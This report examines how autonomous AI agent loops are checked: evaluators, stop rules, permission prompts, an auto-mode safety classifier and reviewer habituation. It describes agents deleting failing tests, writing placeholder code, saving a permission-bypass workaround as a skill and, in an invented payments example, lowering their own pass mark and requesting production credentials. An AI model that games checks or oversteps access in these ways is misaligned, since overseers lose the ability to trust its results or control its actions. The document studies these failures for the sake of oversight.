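# Iterative review in autonomous AI agents, and when structural changes need separate review

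## What is an agent loop, and what can change between rounds?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated rounds, using software that lets it run programs, edit files or send messages. In each round, the agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result and revises. Most revisions improve only the work, such as fixing a patch so that it compiles. Others change the agent itself, such as what it remembers. The field has no agreed name for changes to an agent's goals, permissions, capabilities, evaluator (whatever judges its work) or way of updating itself, so "structural change" is used here as a working term. The practical problem is deciding when such a change needs its own review, separate from the checks on the agent's routine work.

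According to Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent directs its own steps and choice of tools. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a message and waits for the next one. In the post's example, an employee asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and vendor, and submits the expense. The employer's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude might find that it doesn't have the cap amount, ask whether to fetch the expense policy, and continue with a corrected plan.

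### One round, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, and the user's request. The model then responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

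In this design, the model plans by generating text before it acts. The tool call is the action and the appended output is the observation. The model evaluates and revises when it reads that output and chooses the next step. In the basic loop, the model alone decides when the work is finished. There is an independent evaluator (a test suite, a scoring rule, another model or a person) only if somebody adds one, and some designs give planning, generating and evaluating to separate agents. According to Osmani's *Plan-Act-Observe Loop*, a loop can also stop when the token budget is used up, when it reaches a time limit or a maximum number of iterations, or when the agent gets stuck and asks for help.

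The prompt grows with every tool call, and once it passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. If the user changes the approval settings during a conversation, Codex appends a message with the new ones. External tool servers can also change which tools they offer during a conversation. By round 40, an agent may be working with a different prompt, tools and permissions, even though the model has not changed.

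### From ReAct to loop engineering

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a model alternate between acting and writing down "thoughts". A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the prompt and guides the next action. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, received no new training, only one or two worked examples in its prompt. It beat earlier methods based on imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that interleaving thought with action explains the gains. In its experiments, the interleaving contributed nothing, and the gains came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks. That is a serious objection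 to ReAct as a theory of planning, but it matters less for the history of the loop, since products such as Codex now run the cycle of generating, calling a tool and reading the output.

ReAct agents often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a way to learn from a failed attempt without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The actor reads the lesson on its next try. In ALFWorld, a crude rule triggered reflection when the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions in all. With reflection triggered this way, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, while ReAct alone stopped improving after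 six or seven trials. The memory usually held only one to three lessons, but they carried over from one attempt to the next.

In both systems a person still assigned each task. In June 2026 several developers announced they had stopped assigning tasks themselves. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said his job was now to write loops that prompt Claude. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) named the practice. In Osmani's example, a scheduled job reads the previous day's test failures, open issues and code changes every morning and writes its findings to a file. One agent drafts a fix in an isolated copy of the code, a second agent reviews the draft, and the next morning's run uses the file to determine where to pick up.

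In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "loop": the ordinary programming loop, the agent's inner cycle of tool calls, and the "loop specification" that a person writes, which consists of a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory. He would call a scheduled prompt a loop only if the result of one turn changes the next action. The inner cycle and the schedule around it have much the same stages, so a round can be as short as one tool call or as long as a whole scheduled run.

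It is unclear how common autonomous loops are. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) searched 36,487 open-source repositories in August 2026 and confirmed autonomous loops in 217 of them, or 0.59%. Most of those loops only reviewed proposed code changes. The search could not detect schedulers that run inside the tools or on a developer's laptop, so the true share is probably higher. The researchers also found no systematic evidence for the productivity claims, and they report the sceptics' view that a loop is "a renamed cron job" (an ordinary scheduled script).

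### What an agent consists of

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, though they define it differently. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails and counts tools separately, while Bolin uses it for the core loop and its execution logic. In the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) defines it as everything that mediates between the model's output and action in the outside world. This report uses the broad sense, in which the harness gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. The agent's environment is the files, websites and databases it acts on.

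Changing an agent's harness can matter as much as changing its model. Liu cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, from 48.1% to 95.1% without changing the model. He concludes that evaluating the model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent. The same reasoning applies to an agent that edits its own harness.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into model, context, tools and architecture, where context covers both instructions and memory. Its formula has no separate term for permissions or the evaluator. The table adds both because any account of oversight should include them.

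| Part | What it holds | How a loop can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model learned in training | Further training on the agent's own runs |
| Instructions | Standing prompts and project files that the agent reads at the start | Edits to those files |
| Memory | Lessons, preferences, records of progress | New or revised entries after a run |
| Tools and skills | Programs the agent can call, and saved procedures for recurring jobs | New skills, or edits to existing ones |
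| Workflow | The order of steps, the division of labour among agents, the stopping rules | Edits to the code that coordinates them |
| Permissions | The files, accounts and actions open to the agent | A request to a person, or an edit if the settings file is writable |
| Evaluator | Tests, pass marks, scoring rules, judging models | Edits to any of these that the agent can reach |

The table has no row for the goal because the goal is usually split between the instructions and the stopping rule. In *What is loop engineering?*, an IBM explainer, Belcic and Stryker (2026) advise against goals like "make my website load faster" and prefer an instruction to stop once the code passes all unit tests and meets the stated requirements. In a loop that follows this advice, the tests define much of the goal.

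A repository may contain both a product's source code and a context file such as AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to behave in that project. An agent working there can change the product and the instructions for the next agent in the same commit. Lulla and colleagues found 384 such context files in which coding tools had made most of the recent commits, but they could not tell whether those commits came from unattended loops or from developers at a keyboard. Liu lists modified skill and context files among the risks of the harness because they shape later behaviour.

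### Three depths of change

An agent's changes also differ in how far they reach. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish local improvement (revisions within a task), persistent system adaptation (lasting updates) and recursive development (changes to the procedure that produces or admits updates).

An in-task revision changes only the work the agent is producing. For example, an agent may rewrite a function after a failed test, but it starts the next task with the same weights, memory and tools as before.

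A persistent update carries over into later tasks. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents that make the same mistake by using a workaround to bypass a permission. The first agent retains nothing, but the second saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and applies the skill again in later work. A model trained on those later runs may learn to use the workaround too. Later tasks can also call the skill without retrieving information about the situation that led to it.

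The deepest change is to the update procedure itself, meaning the code that proposes new versions or the criteria for deciding which ones to keep. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a research system that can change its own update procedure. It puts an agent that does tasks and a "meta agent" that writes new versions of the system in a single editable program, so the meta agent can rewrite itself. Gong and colleagues count a revision as recursive development only if it affects how later updates come about. An agent that revises its own coordinating code and scores better on a benchmark has made a persistent update, but that alone doesn't meet their criterion. They say many current systems adapt persistently without changing their update procedures.

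How deeply a change alters an agent is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. An agent can send a payment to the wrong account without changing itself, while a saved note about indentation may last for years and do no harm. The line between changes within a task and changes that outlast it is also unclear. Reflexion's lessons persist after an attempt, but they are used for retries of the same task. In a loop that runs every night, whether a change outlasts the task depends on where one task ends and the next begins.

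### Proposal, selection and commitment

A persistent update takes three steps, and each is a place where a person or a program could intervene. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, give a notation for them, which in slightly simplified form runs as follows. The agent at round $t$ is

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the model's weights, $M_t$ its memory and context (instructions included), $T_t$ its tools and skills, and $W_t$ its workflow. The agent works through the round and leaves a record of what it did, $\tau_t$, for which it receives feedback, $f_t$. Then:

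$$\text{Propose:}\quad \Delta_t = P(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

$$\text{Select:}\quad \delta_t^{*} = \mathrm{Select}(\Delta_t;\ \hat{u}_t, c_t)$$

$$\text{Commit:}\quad A_{t+1} = U(A_t, \delta_t^{*})$$

The proposal mechanism $P$ turns the record and the feedback into a set of candidate changes, $\Delta_t$. The selection step picks one of them, $\delta_t^{*}$, which may be "no update". It uses $\hat{u}_t$, an estimate of how useful a candidate is according to the current evaluator, and $c_t$, the evidence of safety and authorisation that a candidate must have before it can be applied. The update operator $U$ then writes the change into the agent or quarantines it, producing the next round's agent, $A_{t+1}$.

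In the earlier example of the permission-bypassing workaround, the record $\tau_t$ contains the workaround, and the feedback $f_t$ is a high score because the task succeeded. $P$ proposes saving the workaround as a skill. If usefulness were the only test, the candidate would be accepted and $T_{t+1}$ would contain a skill for bypassing permissions. Only $c_t$ can stop this, and only if someone has written a condition that covers permissions. Chen and colleagues state the principle as "utility does not authorize promotion". They add that a candidate that passes $c_t$ has satisfied only the controls in force at that round, and those may omit things that users care about.

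The notation also separates the three depths. After an in-task revision, the selected change is "no update", and $A_{t+1}$ equals $A_t$ except for the working context. A persistent update alters one or more of the four components of $A_t$. A deeper change alters $P$, the selection rule, $\hat{u}_t$, $c_t$ or $U$. None of these is among the four components, so a log that records only the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow would not show the change. To account for this, Gong and colleagues give the evaluator and the updater their own time indices and ask developers to track changes to either as part of the system's configuration.

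### An invented example: the payments library

In this hypothetical example, a coding agent works overnight on a company's software library, which handles card charges and refunds. The agent is instructed to fix open bugs and keep the tests passing. It can write to the whole repository, including a folder of saved skills and a settings file with the pass mark, which is the share of tests that must succeed before a fix counts as done. It has credentials for a test environment where no real money moves. An engineer reads its summary in the morning.

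- In round 1, a test shows that refunds in Japanese yen come out a hundred times too large. The agent rewrites its patch, and the test passes.
- In round 6, several tests that depend on an outside service pass on one run and fail on the next. The agent saves a skill that skips tests it has found unreliable.
- In round 9, a fix falls just short of the pass mark. The agent lowers the mark from 98% to 95%.
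- In round 12, a customer's bug report describes an error that the agent cannot reproduce in the test environment. It asks for production credentials, which would give it access to live payments.

The agent's log gives a reason for each of the four steps, and the morning summary reports them in one list.

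## How is work checked inside the loop?

In the payments example, the only automatic check overnight was the test suite with its pass mark. The engineer read the summary after the work ended. Developers can build much more review into a running loop by adding scoring rules, a second model that judges the first one's work, caps on rounds and spending, and points where a question goes to a person.

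Tests are the easiest of these checks to trust because a program's output determines whether they pass. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley calls them "backpressure", a term he uses for anything that rejects bad code before the next round builds on it, including compilers, type checkers, static analysers and security scanners. To keep testing fast, he has the agent run only the tests for the code it just changed. Rust's strict compiler catches many errors, but it is slow, and models need several attempts to write code that compiles.

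An agent can pass a test without doing the work. Huntley found that Claude tended to write placeholder code that compiled, and sometimes did so even when a prompt in capital letters forbade it. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, writes that agents very commonly delete failing tests. In an earlier harness, Anthropic tried to prevent this by instructing the agent that removing or editing tests was unacceptable.

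### Knowing when to stop

A done check asks whether the work meets its criterion. A stop rule ends the loop whether or not the work is done. Claude Code's `/goal` command shows how the two fit together. The user types a condition, such as all tests in a folder passing, and Claude keeps working without further prompts. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts:

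- "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the model's reason as guidance.
- "Met" ends the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" ends the goal and records it as failed.

The small model doesn't run commands or open files, so it can confirm that the tests passed only if Claude ran them and the output appears in the conversation. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) warns against treating it as a quality reviewer, since it checks only whether the user's hard rules hold. He gives quality review to a separate agent, which might notice that the agent doing the work measured a page's speed only on desktop when the user cared about mobile.

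A user can add a stop rule to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the small model judges that clause from the conversation too. Claude Code also stops the loop on its own if Claude goes several turns without using a tool, and returns control to the user with the goal still set. If the account runs out of credit, Claude Code clears the goal. In one of Osmani's examples, the goal is a page-performance score of at least 92, and the loop stops after two consecutive turns without improvement or after ten turns in total.

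Without a stop rule, a loop can run too long and spend too much. The essay *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* quotes an official Claude Code plugin that tells the agent not to declare success falsely, even if it believes the task is impossible or has run too long. This is a sensible guard against false claims of success, but it gives the agent no honest way to give up. Unless the user caps the number of rounds, an impossible request could keep the loop running indefinitely. Such a cap is easy to add, and the script in AI Hero's *tips for ai coding with ralph wiggum* takes it as an argument. Users should also set a separate spending limit, since Osmani warns that an agent without one can spend a week's budget in an afternoon.

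A loop can also stop to ask a person. Many systems do this by saving the agent's state to a file and sending a notification, but people overlook the notification and the saved state goes out of date. Osmani describes newer platforms that pause the agent with its memory and pending action intact, then resume when the person answers. Developers use such pauses for approving single actions and for questions about the task. Huntley's *everything is a ralph loop* suggests a simpler manual pause after each task, so that the engineer can watch for recurring failures and fix their cause.

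### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published an article by Prithvi Rajasekaran, one of its engineering leads, about a harness that divides work among three agents. He had found that agents asked to judge their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. A separate evaluator is also a language model and tends to judge model-written work leniently, but he found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own output.

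Rajasekaran first tried the idea on web page design. The evaluator scored each page on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, with more weight on the first two because Claude already did well on the others. Worked examples with detailed scores brought its judgments closer to his own. It opened each page in a browser, used it, and wrote a critique for the next round. Runs lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. The generator also had the rubric in its prompt, and even its first-round pages were better than those Claude made without the rubric. The rubric's wording affected style too, as the phrase "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. These results suggest that a rubric can make loops workable for tasks that depend on taste, although Osmani advises against using loops for such tasks. The output then reflects the taste of the rubric's author.

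For whole applications, the planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious but to leave out detailed technical choices, because an early mistake in those would carry through the rest of the build. The generator then builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract. The generator then writes the code and checks its own work. Next, the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and tests the database and the programming interface behind it. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a hard threshold. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails, even if the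 others are high, and the generator gets a detailed list of faults.

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent on a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. According to Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200, about 22 times as much. The single agent's application looked reasonable, but the game didn't work because the characters on screen didn't respond to any input. The harness's planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game was playable, though it had faults such as a wall too high to jump over.

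The third sprint's contract alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. In *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, Fode reproduces some of the evaluator's findings. One concerned a tool that should have filled a rectangle with tiles but placed them only at the start and end of the user's drag. The function for filling the rectangle existed, but nothing triggered it. Findings this specific let the generator fix a fault without investigating it again.

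The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one request, and the harness's designer judged the results himself. The harness also had a planner and a much larger budget, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the evaluator. A single agent with a $200 budget would have been a useful third case.

In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but decided they were not serious and approved the work anyway. It also tended to test only the obvious paths. Rajasekaran went through several rounds of reading its logs, looking for verdicts he disagreed with and rewriting its prompt before he found its grading reasonable. The evaluator ran without supervision only after he had made these corrections from outside the loop, and it still missed layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*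 (2026) likewise concludes that people remain important for calibrating the evaluator and checking quality.

#### What changed with the next model

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back radically, but this hurt performance and made it hard to tell which parts mattered, so he switched to removing one component at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while he was doing this, and with the new model he could drop the sprints. He kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. He ran the evaluator after the build instead of after every sprint.

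The evaluator was unnecessary overhead for work that the new model did reliably alone, but it still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability. In a test build of browser-based music software, which took about 4 hours and $124, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The evaluator was of little help with the music itself because Claude cannot hear.

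According to Anthropic, every component of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and a new model can make that assumption outdated. Developers therefore have a good reason to remove checks as models improve. But removing an evaluator changes how later work is judged, so the decision needs evidence from tasks where the evaluator used to catch faults.

### Fresh starts and long sessions

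A long run eventually fills the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness can then use compaction, as Codex does, which summarises the earlier conversation and continues in the same session. Or it can do a context reset, which starts a new session and uses files to pass on the information that session needs.

In Huntley's "Ralph" method, a one-line script starts a new session with the same prompt file each time a coding agent finishes. In each session, the agent loads the specifications and a to-do list, picks the most important task, completes it, runs the tests, updates the list and saves the code. Huntley works with about 170,000 tokens (word fragments) of context and finds that results get worse as it fills. He accepts the waste of reloading the specifications every round.

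The agent starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, so anything worth keeping has to be saved to disk. Huntley asks it to write down why each test exists, because a later session won't know the reasoning and might delete a test that matters. He also lets it edit its standing instructions when it learns a better way to run the project, and later rounds inherit those edits. Even so, Huntley sometimes wakes up to code that doesn't compile and has to either go back to an earlier version or write new prompts to rescue the current one.

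The official plugin keeps one session going and relies on compaction. According to *Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)*, the developers Huntley and Dex Horthy object that compaction's summaries lose critical context. Anthropic's experience partly supports them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its perceived context limit, and context resets fixed this where compaction didn't. The problem largely went away with Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says had become "dead weight".

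That removes one reason for resets, but summaries can still leave out something a later round needs. Osmani warns that an agent's original goal can lose detail as the harness repeatedly summarises it. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps a full log of events outside the context window, so the harness can look up what a summary left out. All of this comes from developers' accounts of their own systems, and none reports a controlled comparison of the two methods.

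In *Getting started with loops*, de Oliveira and Segner (2026), writing for the Claude Code team, recommend using a second agent with fresh context for code review because the first agent's reasoning hasn't influenced it.

### More rounds can make the work worse

Rajasekaran found that later designs were usually better overall, but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The generator also tended to attempt more complex designs in later rounds. Since the evaluator's scores generally rose as well, a loop that always keeps its latest version may discard the one its owner would have chosen.

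In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, a study from Massachusetts General Hospital, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) measured a more serious version of this problem. They tested Pythia, a system that rewrites its own prompts, on reading a clinical note and deciding whether the patient had a given symptom. They used 400 notes that clinicians had labelled for shortness of breath, chest pain and the "brain fog" of Long COVID, half for developing the prompts and half for validation. Pythia ran on Llama 3.1 70B, and its starting prompt contained only the name of the symptom.

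In each round, Pythia classified the development notes and calculated its sensitivity (the share of notes with the symptom that it found) and specificity (the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly cleared). If either figure was below target, one agent wrote a critique of each relevant error and another used the critiques to write a new prompt. The loop ended when both figures met their targets or after seven rounds.

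For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0. Pythia tightened the prompt to avoid false alarms and began to miss real cases, then loosened it and lost specificity. In rounds 3 and 6 it found no real cases, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97%. Only 3% of the notes mentioned brain fog, so a system that always answers "no" would be right 97% of the time.

The F1 score exposes this failure because it combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged notes that are true cases:

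$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

All three symptoms had lower F1 scores on the validation notes after seven rounds than after one:

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 | Best F1 in any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
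| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. A "guiding agent" monitored the scores and told Pythia to change direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, F1 rose to 0.47 on the development notes but fell to zero on the validation notes, clearly due to overfitting. A "selector agent" let all seven rounds finish and then picked the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes, which avoided the drop to zero. The selected prompts beat expert-written word lists on brain fog (0.25 against 0.058) and chest pain (0.72 against 0.67), but did slightly worse on shortness of breath (0.75 against 0.79).

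The selector chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so the remedy discarded everything the loop did afterwards. Round 2 had produced a better brain-fog prompt, but the selector didn't choose it because the development notes contained too few cases to identify it.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) does not have the data to support its broad lesson, "don't try to steer a chaotic process". At 3% prevalence, a symptom appears in about six of the 200 validation notes, so a single patient moves sensitivity by around 17 percentage points. The guiding agent also matched the selector on shortness of breath, with an F1 of 0.75. The paper claims that losses in F1 strictly followed rarity, but shortness of breath was the most common symptom and lost more than chest pain did. The study also used only one model and one institution's notes. The safer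 conclusion is that a loop should save every version and choose among them using evidence that it did not use to write them.

Other clinical systems have improved through the same kind of revision. *ERIA* (2026) describes an agent that writes reports on EEG recordings of brain activity. Prompt optimisation raised its validation score from 0.51 to 0.63. In *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026), four successive prompts had pass rates of 88.4%, 83.9%, 91.6% and 94.2%. If the developers had stopped when the second prompt did worse, they would have missed the later gains. These pass rates may overstate the improvement because they come from the same ten patients whose failures the developers used to revise the prompts.

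### What a check against fixed criteria misses

All these designs check the work against criteria set in advance. If the criteria are wrong, more rounds can take the agent further in the wrong direction. A month into building a programming language, Huntley noticed that his specification defined one keyword for two opposing uses. The loop had been reloading that specification every round. In HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, a developer reports a similar failure after starting a loop without properly reading the specifications, which turned out to be "way off base".

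A test suite can show that a feature works, but not that the product should have it. Osmani once asked an agent to study competing products and draft changes to fill gaps in his own. He read its research but didn't read the code closely, and almost published the changes. When he looked at them properly, he decided they would add a lot of complexity for little benefit.

Osmani recommends writing the done condition in a separate file before the agent starts, so that the agent can't quietly redefine "done" partway through. The condition itself could still be wrong. Zhang and Xia's *Iterative Review* describes a process in which people revisit the criteria as they work, updating the written specification before the code when the program's logic has to change.

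Anthropic's sprint contract comes closest to this inside an automated loop, because the evaluator reviews the proposed criteria before the generator writes any code. But both agents work from the planner's specification, and neither is assigned to check whether a one-sentence request should become 16 features.

An evaluator of this kind would not have caught the changes in the payments library. In round 9, it would have compared the fix with the lowered pass mark of 95% and accepted it. Its criteria cover the code, so it would not have flagged the lower mark, the skill that skips tests or the request for production credentials.

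## How much do step-by-step approvals catch?

The usual safeguard for a request like the one for production credentials is to have a person approve or deny each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, pausing before it ran a command or changed a file. But people get used to the prompts and stop reading them, and a series of acceptable steps can add up to a result nobody would have accepted.

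### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude laid out a plan for a whole task and asked for approval, however, users rejected it 39% of the time.

Even a careful reviewer would approve most prompts, because most commands are harmless. A user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. The gap in approval rates suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands, but it doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

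Many users skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue and that tools should not treat it as a stable preference.

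The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

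### One dangerous command among routine ones

To test the prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

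The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a classifier that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other two cells of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved |
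|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If a person had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and an engineer guarding a live database might read more closely. Being evaluated may also have made the testers more careful, so the study could understate or overstate how much people normally catch. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that the classifier would become the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for the study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

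People were much more alert in a small independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

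The two block rates aren't directly comparable. Yan's experiment had only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language and gave the recipient or the amount of money. The actions were also milder and more varied. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven allowed a public post saying the user was travelling. Still, the experiment suggests that 13.6% is a poor guide to what people can catch when prompts are few and clear.

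Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. Still, the result suggests that fewer prompts may not lead people to pay closer attention.

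### What an automatic classifier checks

In the design Anthropic described in March, tools that only read files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those later through version control. A classifier checks the remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. It first makes a fast yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. The actions its rules cover include irreversible deletion, sending data to outsiders, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permission settings.

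The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to win approval. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides whether to approve actions.

In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, this system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, though 52 cases are too few to give a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't authorise overwriting the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions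 but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Later tests were also favourable, though limited. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model did the grading, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users choose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

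In the payments example, the skill that skips unreliable tests and the lowered pass mark are both edits inside the repository. The March design exempts project edits, so neither would have reached the classifier.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how Claude Code users supervised the agent before auto mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

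Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues against requiring people to approve every action, which it expects would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It would rather focus on whether someone is in a position to intervene.

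The rise in interruptions shows that experienced users are watching, but it is weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. And someone has to be present to interrupt, but nobody was there when the payments agent lowered the pass mark overnight.

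Reviewers of finished code also approve more of it as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) in open-source projects. They approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they didn't measure code quality directly, and more approvals would be reasonable if the agents' code improved.

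### When output outgrows review

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer called in June 2025 for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The company roughly met that target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with enough data to analyse, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a smaller gain, about 1.5 times, to AI use itself.

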